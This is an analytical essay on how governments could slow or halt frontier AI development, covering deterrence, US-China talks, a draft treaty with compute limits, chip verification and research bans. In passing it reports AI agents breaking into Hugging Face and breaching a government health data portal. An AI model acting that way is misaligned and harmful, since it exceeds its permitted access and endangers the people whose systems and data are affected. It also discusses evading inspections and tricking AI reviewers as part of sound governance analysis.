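Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield made a related argument about companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They thought competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety, and that companies would cooperate more readily if they trusted one another, gained more from cooperating together, lost less by cooperating alone, gained less by cheating, and all suffered more if nobody cooperated.

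Each of these corresponds to something in the game. For instance, if governments shared the benefits of existing AI, so that joint restraint was worth 8 instead of 6, holding back would become worthwhile at a risk of 3.3% instead of 6.7%.

Carlsmith's argument relies mostly on how terrible a catastrophe would be, so it persuades only people who think one is reasonably likely. For people who don't, the 2019 paper offers more ways to change competitors' incentives. But many of these work better for companies than for countries, because courts and customers can punish a careless company, and a regulator can make all companies follow the same rules. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about regulation within one country, but less so than about agreements between rival governments. The objection from competition is therefore weakest against a national law that binds every company, at least until foreign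 rivals become a concern.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival governments might slow one another down without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country that tried to dominate the world through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. If the threat is believable, no country makes the attempt. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

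This has an advantage over Carlsmith's argument because a government only has to fear its rival, not believe that AI could escape human control. In the game with a 2% risk, racing alone is worth 8.8. If the other side could wreck half of such attempts, leaving the racer with nothing each time, racing alone would be worth 4.4, which is less than the 6 for holding back together.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that the arrangement would be stable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an internationally agreed halt instead. The arrangement depends on each country being able to see and disrupt its rivals' progress. This is probably possible while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips in large buildings, but that could change. Security at the leading projects would also have to be strong enough to stop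 criminals from stealing a model, yet weak enough to let foreign governments in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high.

Carlsmith also calls it "dangerously unstable", because countries would keep trying to improve their defences. But he considers it a serious advantage that governments could end up in this situation without planning it.

A country would also struggle to know when to attack, since no single step in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch. A government that waited for certainty might act too late, but acting on suspicion might start a war over a training run that would never have produced a superintelligence. Either side might mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. The threat of sabotage could discourage an obvious attempt to pull far ahead, but it is a poor way to manage competition between two countries improving their models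 at about the same speed.

### Reassuring the country that is behind

A leading country could instead try to make its rivals less afraid of losing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. In the paper, "restraint" means this promise about how to use AI, so the proposal wouldn't by itself slow development.

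Patell and Guest worry that China's leaders might start a preventive war, even at the risk of nuclear escalation, if America seemed about to gain permanent military dominance. They consider it very uncertain whether AI could provide that kind of dominance, but a war could start because one side believed it would.

The promise is hard to make believable. A public pledge gives a government a reason to keep its word, since breaking it would damage its reputation. But suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from dominance and lose 10 from the damage to its reputation. It would make the pledge, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because consequences that matter to a country today may look trivial once it has become far more powerful.

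They also describe a type shift problem, in which a rival might trust the present government but worry about the next one, or expect the same leaders to become more aggressive once they could dominate everyone. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they benefited from it.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make an attack harder or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. Their possible steps towards restraint include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and using hardware to prevent models from having certain capabilities. Some of their other ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

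They admit that none of this would fully reassure a country that was sure it was about to lose everything. But a real government would be unsure whether AI could bring dominance, whether America was close to it, and whether America would abuse it. Slightly more confidence that America wouldn't abuse it might be enough to prevent an attack.

Reassurance could also make an agreement to slow down easier. Suppose the winner of a safe race in the 20% game would leave the loser alone, so the loser could expect 4 instead of 0. A country would then need only a 23% chance that its rival would hold back, down from one in three, to make holding back the better choice. Reassurance would do little in the 2% game, where racing would still be the better choice whatever the rival did.

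### What Washington and Beijing say and do

The American government mostly talks as though it were in the 2% game. Trump has called superintelligence "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He opposes "any form of globalist regulation". After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports.

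Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, says that America "must stay ahead". He told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from dangerous Chinese models and that America's frontier companies are the best defence. He is wrong about the year's most prominent attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* adds that Australia later blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching a government health data portal.

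China's leaders talk more about oversight. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that before the September summit, China stressed keeping advanced systems under human control, while Trump opposed new limits that might slow development. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But Beijing also wants the technology to advance, and Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that it describes talks with Washington as a way to do that.

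China is also trying to catch up. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because they want to build their own. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. We can't tell from this whether China would join a credible agreement to slow down, because in either game a country that is behind has to try to catch up if it expects the leader to keep going.

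The two governments have at least begun to talk. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a direct channel for AI incidents. Arab48 notes that the White House didn't specify in its document which agencies would run the channel, how it would work or what incidents it would cover.

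Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he thought the two sides would focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would need to agree on when to warn each other. Amodei's proposed law would require such reporting from American companies near the frontier.

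Bessent described a slightly larger agenda on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the new rule also limits Chinese companies' remote use of such chips, which they had been accessing through data centres abroad.

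According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said this wouldn't affect their competition for AI supremacy (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Even if both sides keep to it, it covers only how they use AI and doesn't limit how capable they make it.

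The talks could still be useful, because regular warnings about accidents would give each government some evidence of how the other behaves. Evidence that AI is dangerous might also move both governments from the first game towards the second. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

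### The UN and the G20

The UN has avoided binding rules on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a series of global meetings on how to govern it. The panel can give governments a shared account of the risks, which might bring their beliefs closer together, but it can't order anyone to slow down.

The G20 group of large economies is moving away from AI oversight under its American presidency. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington planned to press other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists AI on the G20 agenda mainly as a field for innovation, alongside deregulation and plentiful energy. The leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в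 Майами* (2026), so the two could discuss AI again there.

Britain plans to take a different approach when it hosts the summit in Manchester in November 2027. Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), which relays a report in The Economist, says the theme will be global standards for regulating AI. Britain hopes to use the work of its AI Security Institute to mediate between America and China. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, admits that it won't be easy to find controls that both countries accept.

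### Congress

American policy could change sooner than that. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Data centres affect electricity bills and local land, so many of those voters may not have been thinking about superintelligence.

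The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence had little chance in the outgoing Republican Congress. Republicans and Democrats had struggled to agree even on weaker rules, as Cappelletti (2026) notes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The new majorities improve the bill's chances of getting a hearing more than its chances of becoming law. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote to advance it. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him, which would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted for it.

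Rules for the most advanced models have a better chance, because members of both parties support bills that would make developers manage their risks. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), such bills will probably still be hard to pass, since Congress moves slowly and Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back. Democrats also haven't agreed on who should write the rules. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

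Congress may act first on chip exports, possibly before the new members arrive in January. Tighter export controls would slow China without slowing American companies.

### How much room the American lead leaves

Trump says America leads "by a lot". McGuire agrees that it is ahead, but thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. METR has since found that research at Anthropic had sped up, so the gap may have grown.

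If America's lead is seven months and China keeps its present pace, America could stop completely for seven months, or go at half speed for 14, before China caught up. That is enough time for Anthropic's six-week delay or Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk, let alone for delaying superintelligence until 2040. America could pause for longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models and methods, because they would have less to copy.

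America's lead in chips is probably longer. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind". But better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a project that started with equally good methods and a tenth of the computing power could catch up in a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. The estimated halving time ranges from five to 14 months, so the project with a tenth could take anywhere from about 17 months to nearly four years.

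These longer times matter most for an agreement that one side secretly breaks. They suggest that a joint halt could survive some cheating for a year or more if inspectors kept the cheater's computing power small. If America slowed down alone, only export controls would limit China's computing power, and smugglers already get around some of those.

Contrary to the objection from competition, America could therefore slow down briefly without China's agreement and without losing its lead. But using up the whole lead could be dangerous. In the Armstrong model, the leader's safety depends on its distance from the second team, and a leader whose rival has caught up must drop all its precautions or lose. A slowdown of a few months would be much safer if both governments used the time to negotiate a longer one, but American officials now describe the lead as something to keep.

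## What an enforceable halt would need

If the United States and China agreed to stop building more capable AI, each would want proof that the other had stopped. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to provide that proof in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

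Under the draft, an Executive Council would govern the agreement and a technical body would organise inspections. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and each could veto its decisions.

The draft treaty defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so inspectors would presume that anyone who trained a model beyond certain limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. This avoids the problem of the Sanders–Casar bill, whose definition arguably covers existing models, but it makes the treaty's effectiveness depend on how well those limits are set.

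### The limits on training

The limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform while training a model:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any other training run above 10²² FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs need neither.

The ban on new models starts at a low level of training compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, is above the limit, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but couldn't train new ones on the same scale. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would start at 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because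 better methods will make models of any given size more capable.

To get approval, a developer would have to show the technical body its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to agree in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

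*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes setting the limit based on how long a skilled team would need to go from that limit to a dangerous system. For example, if governments need three months to notice a violation and three more to stop it, the limit should be low enough that this would take more than six months.

A limit on FLOP doesn't guarantee such a gap. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. An inspector who visited once a week could easily miss that. Someone would have to monitor large data centres continuously or make them physically unable to train models.

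### Why chips are the lever

Developers also need data, electricity and skilled people, but very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors in AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory those chips use. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and their mirrors come from one German supplier, Zeiss. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday note in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to smuggle.

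Training the most advanced models is also hard to hide. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, said that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. He also said that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Businesses also leave a long paper trail when they buy chips, so they can deduct the cost from their taxes.

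Krueger (2026) likewise argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that a pause needs to target chips. Blocking a data centre in one town does much less, since its owner can install the same chips elsewhere.

The main weakness of relying on the supply chain is that China is trying to build its own. Chinese companies already make some AI chips and the second-best kind of printing machine, though Fithian says they still need foreign parts. The longer governments wait, the less control the present suppliers will give them.

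The draft treaty's rules for chips apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would have 120 days to find all such clusters in its territory and put them in declared facilities. It would have to update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Large data centres could stay where they were and private owners could keep their chips, but inspectors would need access. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

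Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where approval becomes necessary, and about two years to reach 10²⁴. To stop people from evading this with many small clusters, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they have fast connections or work together on the same job.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory until they were installed in a declared facility, and the council could limit how many chips the world made each year. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations and six track production, but only two cap it.

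### What inspectors could detect

Inspectors would mainly need to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). With current methods, chips need much faster connections for training than for inference. Inspectors could look for signs of training in a data centre's network traffic, power use and heat. They could also replace the fast cables with slow ones, so that the chips could still run finished models for customers but couldn't train a large model together.

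| Method | What it detects or prevents | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power use and sales records | Data centres with about 10,000 chips or more | Small or scattered clusters | Governments can use it now |
| Chip registers and factory monitoring | New chips that go missing | Chips sold before tracking began | Designed but untried on this scale |
| Inspectors, cameras and network readings | Training at declared sites | Undeclared chips | Inspectors could start soon, but the methods need work |
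| Rerunning a sample of declared work | False reports about what chips did | Work on undeclared chips | Early research |
| Slow connections between chips | Large-scale training at declared sites | Training methods that need little communication | Possible now |
| Controls built into chips | Unapproved uses, even from a distance | Old chips without the controls, and tampering | Two to five years for secure versions |
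| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects | Small, loyal teams | National schemes exist, but no international one |
| Switching chips off | All work at declared sites | Undeclared chips | Possible now, but very costly |

A 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security estimated that secure controls would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues still used this estimate more than a year later because they knew of no significant progress. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that ways of enforcing rules on the chip itself are still mostly policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build.

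Some researchers are working on less intrusive controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could prove how much computing a job used without revealing anything else about it. But a treaty that allowed 120 days to register chips would still have to rely on inspectors for its first few years.

*The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do if they didn't trust the monitoring. They could show rivals everything that runs on their chips. As a last resort, they could disconnect the chips and let rivals' inspectors check that they stayed off. This would be much easier to verify, but the country would lose the income from existing AI services, so fewer governments would agree to it.

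People disagree about whether the available methods are good enough. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI has assessed AI risks for the American government, told Shapira that no existing technology can confidently verify that China has stopped. Fithian agrees that the tools need more time but thinks they don't have to be very sensitive, because anyone trying to advance the frontier would have to cheat on an enormous scale.

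Which of them is right depends on what inspectors have to rule out. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days, so inspectors might never be sure that everyone was obeying the treaty. But if OpenAI's chips were no faster than H100s, that cluster would need at least 33 years to repeat Astra's training with the same methods. Until training methods improved, inspectors could therefore be much more confident that nobody was secretly overtaking the frontier.

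### When training needs fewer chips

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years, the same capability would need only 1/243 (1/3⁵) as much computing. A fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would then allow a model as capable as one that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. To hold capability to what 10²⁵ FLOP can achieve today, governments would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²² FLOP.

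The rate is uncertain. Carlsmith uses an eight-month halving time, which is close to threefold a year. The table shows how much a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall over five years to keep capability constant at that rate, at both ends of that estimate's range, and at the tenfold estimate from Cunningham's group.

| Yearly improvement | Total after five years | New limit, in FLOP | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
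|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | About 20 times | 5 × 10²³ | About a year |
| 3 times | 243 times | 4 × 10²² | A month |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | About 4,100 times | 2.4 × 10²¹ | Under two days |
| 10 times | 100,000 times | 10²⁰ | Under two hours |

With threefold annual progress, a cluster too small to need monitoring could pass the new limit in a month, so governments would have to keep lowering the size at which monitoring starts. After three years, that threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one. Scher and colleagues don't know whether monitoring consumer computers is possible, and they think it would be wrong even if it were.

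A rough formula shows how long inspectors could keep up:

years = ln(chips needed today ÷ chips a cheater could hide) ÷ ln(yearly improvement).

If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today and a cheater could hide 1,000, inspectors have a little over four years before the hidden chips are enough, assuming the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. They have nearly eight years if the yearly factor is 1.8, and only two if it is ten. If inspectors could find smaller clusters, so that a cheater could hide only 100 chips, they would have more than six years at the threefold rate.

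Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed for the same result by a factor of about 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. Another such invention could make a safe limit dangerous before governments had time to change it. The draft would let the head of the technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

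These calculations may exaggerate what a small secret project could do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that several of the most important improvements work differently at small and large scales. A method that saves a lot of computing in a large data centre might save much less on a few hundred hidden chips. The rates also come from years when companies were free to look for better methods, and a halt would try to stop that search.

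### Chips that can't train

In October 2026, Eichengreen, Fithian, Holliday and more than twenty other researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which governments would gradually remove the hardware that can train advanced models. It would have three steps:

1. Governments find and register the chips that can train models, and check that nobody is using them for that.
2. Chipmakers stop making them and make inference-only chips instead.
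3. Owners retire the old chips as the new ones arrive.

One kind of inference-only chip has the weights of an approved model built into its circuits. Training changes the weights, so a chip with fixed weights can't do it. Companies already make such chips, but buyers have little reason to choose them when a better model will replace the old one within months. A pause would make them more attractive, because approved models would stay current for years.

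The three researchers' op-ed, which Mint published in English, says the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus it could last "maybe 10 years". He said the full ten years would require both the United States and China to take part, and each would have to want a pause provided it could confirm that the other was complying.

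A pause could not last ten years if algorithmic progress continues at its present pace. With the earlier figures of 100,000 chips needed and 1,000 hidden, a ten-year pause would hold only if training became at most about 1.6 times as efficient each year. The researchers are more concerned about models well beyond Astra, which they think would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. If such a model needed 500,000 chips, the limit would rise to almost 1.9 times a year. But if efficiency tripled each year, even this larger margin would last less than six years. A ten-year pause therefore needs much slower algorithmic progress, much better detection of hidden chips, or some of both.

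Retiring old chips makes violations of the agreement easier to detect, because fewer chips are left to hide, and slows down any country that abandons it. The draft treaty leaves training chips in place under supervision, and Scher and colleagues admit that a government might be able to use them quickly if it threw out the inspectors. Once a hardwired pause was complete, that government would have to make new training chips first. But its factories would still exist, so inspectors would have to watch them as closely as the data centres.

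The plan would give the developers of approved models a near-monopoly, which its authors think governments would have to regulate. A dangerous flaw in a model would also be hard to correct once the model was built into millions of chips. Alignment researchers would still need to train models, and the plan could allow this at a few internationally run sites where all the work was open to inspection.

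### Restrictions on research

The draft treaty restricts research as well as chips, because better methods could undermine limits on chips alone. It would ban or closely monitor research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, makes it cheaper to train, spreads training across small clusters, or produces better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Scher estimates that a believable ban would cut the effort spent on advanced AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, ten years at a tenth of the effort would produce roughly one year of progress at today's rate, a threefold gain instead of a 59,000-fold one. A research ban could therefore do more to keep the limits effective than any improvement in inspection. But the remaining research would probably include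 the best-funded secret projects, so output might fall less than total effort.

Enforcing the ban would be hard because AI research often needs little equipment. Scher cites a study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the new methods they used could be developed with fewer than eight H100s. The treaty would let people own up to 16 without monitoring, and he knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. Researchers often need many more chips to check that an idea works at full scale, so inspectors have a better chance of catching them at that stage.

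Inspectors could also monitor AI researchers, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to the most advanced work. Scher lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance. To find secret projects, he gives priority to whistleblowers, who could report anonymously and receive money or asylum. The American financial regulator already pays people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also interview researchers, search their computers under international warrants, or run sting operations. Scher also lists polygraph tests, although scientists haven't established that they screen people reliably.

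The companies building the leading models would have to accept closer supervision. Full-time auditors could work in their offices, and an AI system could read their code and report only signs of banned research. Inspectors could also test models for improvements that the companies' declared work didn't explain. But someone would have to check that the companies sent all their code for review and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer. Both governments would also have to trust the reviewer, and a model made in either country might favour its maker.

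AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a simpler version that relies on systems the companies already have. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they couldn't change anything. This would probably work well at companies that governments know about, but it wouldn't reveal an undeclared laboratory.

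AI systems that do research are a harder problem. When Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty in 2025, it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up AI research very much. They warned that if models that could do so existed before the halt began, governments would have to control how people used them as well as how they trained new ones, which would be more intrusive. Given METR's findings at Anthropic, such models may already exist.

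The hardwired pause has the same gap. Its chips couldn't train a better model, but an approved model running on them could still suggest better training methods, and someone with a few hidden training chips could test those. Inspectors would have to check what people asked approved models to do. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. But AI systems are easier to copy and hide, and smaller ones can run on ordinary computers.

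The ban would also make some safety work harder. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful, so the same experiment could count as alignment research or as banned research. The list of approved techniques would slow alignment researchers, because they couldn't try a new training method on a medium-sized model until officials approved it. Governments would have to update the list quickly, or they would delay the research the halt was meant to allow time for.

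### Cheats and outsiders

Members wouldn't sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that refused to join. Those countries could still rent chips in member countries under monitoring, so they could benefit from AI without owning the hardware. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would complicate joining. The draft therefore suggests that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

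If a country seemed to be cheating, it would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could order an inspection of a suspicious site, and the government there would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

The council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so China and the United States, as members, could each block inspections of their own sites. This seems a serious flaw in a treaty meant mainly to reassure those two countries about each other. Their intelligence agencies would keep watching independently, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious, but a refusal would be weaker evidence than an inspection's findings.

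Members would normally begin with sanctions against a country building superintelligence. If those failed, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking, why, and what would make them stop, and they could not keep any territory.

A member could act without the council's permission on evidence it considered credible. This would bring back much of the danger in deterrence by sabotage, although registers and inspections would make false alarms less likely. A threat to bomb a small country's data centre is also much more believable than a threat to bomb one in China or the United States, so force would be least useful against the countries most able to build superintelligence.

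### Starting the halt and ending it

Scher and colleagues would begin with measures that increase openness and trust, and add stricter rules later. Governments could also register the largest data centres first. In one version, they would have ten days to declare those with more than 100,000 chips and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. This would quickly bring most of the dangerous capacity under supervision, but give owners of smaller clusters time to hide them.

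A country could start even sooner with a simpler rule. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests temporarily requiring companies to use all their chips to serve customers, which would leave none for training models or running their own AI researchers. The group sees this as a stopgap until better rules let training resume. The rule would be easier to enforce than most alternatives because inspectors wouldn't have to judge which training was safe.

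The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after four things had happened:

- Alignment researchers had solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Governments could prevent misuse and stop dangerous models from spreading.
- A cautious project under worldwide monitoring was ready to continue development.

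Governments could add other conditions, such as dealing with unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are more specific than those in the Statement on Superintelligence, but "years" and "agreed" are still open to dispute. The council would also have to agree unanimously to lift the limits, so either of the two governments could keep them in place. The halt would therefore continue by default, unless a country left the treaty or broke it.

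### Approving the next step without sharing secrets

If both governments thought it might be safe to go further, they would need a way to approve a particular model. Carlsmith raises the problem that foreign inspectors may then need to see a developer's secret methods. Anthropic withheld the design of its models even from METR, whereas the draft treaty would require companies to show their code and data to Chinese officials.

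That is less of a problem during the halt, when developers could use only techniques on the approved list and would have few new secrets to protect. It becomes much more serious when someone wants to build a model that goes beyond existing ones.

One option is a single auditor that every developer trusts. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a version for companies, in which one auditor tests everyone's models and all the companies pause if any model fails. The auditor would report the results and keep the methods to itself. Companies in one country might accept this if competition law allowed it, but China and the United States have no outside body that both would trust with their most advanced technology.

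Technology could protect some secrets. A chip could prove that a training run stayed below a size limit without revealing the code, but that wouldn't show whether a larger model would be safe. An AI reviewer could read everything and report only yes or no, but each government would have to trust the reviewer's judgment on the question that human experts found hardest.

The remaining option is to develop the next model in one international project, in line with the conditions for ending the halt. The partners would then keep no secrets from one another about that model. But the project would concentrate power, so governments would need to agree on who controlled it before approving its first training run.

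### What exists and what is missing

- Finding data centres with 10,000 chips or more: exists.
- Control over the supply of advanced chips: exists, but will weaken if China completes its own supply chain.
- Checking that declared chips are switched off: exists.
- A treaty text with numerical limits and deadlines: designed.
- A full register of chips, with monitoring of factories: designed.
- Telling training from inference at declared sites: designed, and possible with inspectors before secure chips are ready.
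- Replacing training chips with inference-only chips: designed, though some inference-only chips already exist.
- Penalties for outsiders: designed.
- Inspections that neither the United States nor China can block: unsolved.
- Finding hidden clusters of fewer than about 1,000 chips: unsolved.
- Keeping limits effective as training methods improve: unsolved, unless a ban on research works.
- Detecting banned research by small teams or AI systems: unsolved.
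- An agreed standard for when the next model is safe enough: unsolved.
- Applying that standard without giving a rival the developer's methods: unsolved.

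## What past restraint of technology shows

People who think restraint is hopeless often say that nobody has ever held back a useful technology. Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate all work, makes a more careful version of this claim in *The future of AI is already written*. It compares humanity to a stream flowing down into a valley and says that bans "only delay the inevitable".

The claim that no technology can be stopped is false. Mechanize itself cites human cloning, which scientists have left alone worldwide, and nuclear power, which the United States nearly stopped building. The more careful claim, that a ban can only delay a technology, is harder to refute, because even a ban that has lasted fifty years could end tomorrow. But it concedes that delay is possible, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make AI much safer. A rebuttal from the Cosmos Institute calls the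 belief in inevitability closer to faith than law, and objects that it excuses people who choose to speed up harmful technologies. Mechanize would profit if nobody slowed AI down, though that doesn't tell us whether it is right about history.

### Technologies people didn't pursue

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people slowed or avoided for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, fracking and a lot of medicine. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. She also argues that if a superintelligence would probably kill its makers, they have no economic reason to build it, so restraint might need little more than good information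 about the danger. That would work only if developers came to agree about the danger, which they currently don't.

Some of her evidence is about neglect rather than restraint. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. The delay shows that people can leave something very valuable undeveloped for a decade even when nobody is trying to hold it back.

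AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) draws on three cases that the group studied in more detail: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering (here, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). Geoengineering might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, yet scientists and campaigners have prevented most research on it. This taboo proved fragile when the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

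AI Impacts mainly doubts whether anyone in its cases was really tempted to pursue the technology. A company that cooled the planet couldn't have charged everyone who benefited, so its own gain would have been tiny compared with the total benefit. AI companies can charge their customers, so these cases are weaker evidence about AI than the total benefits suggest.

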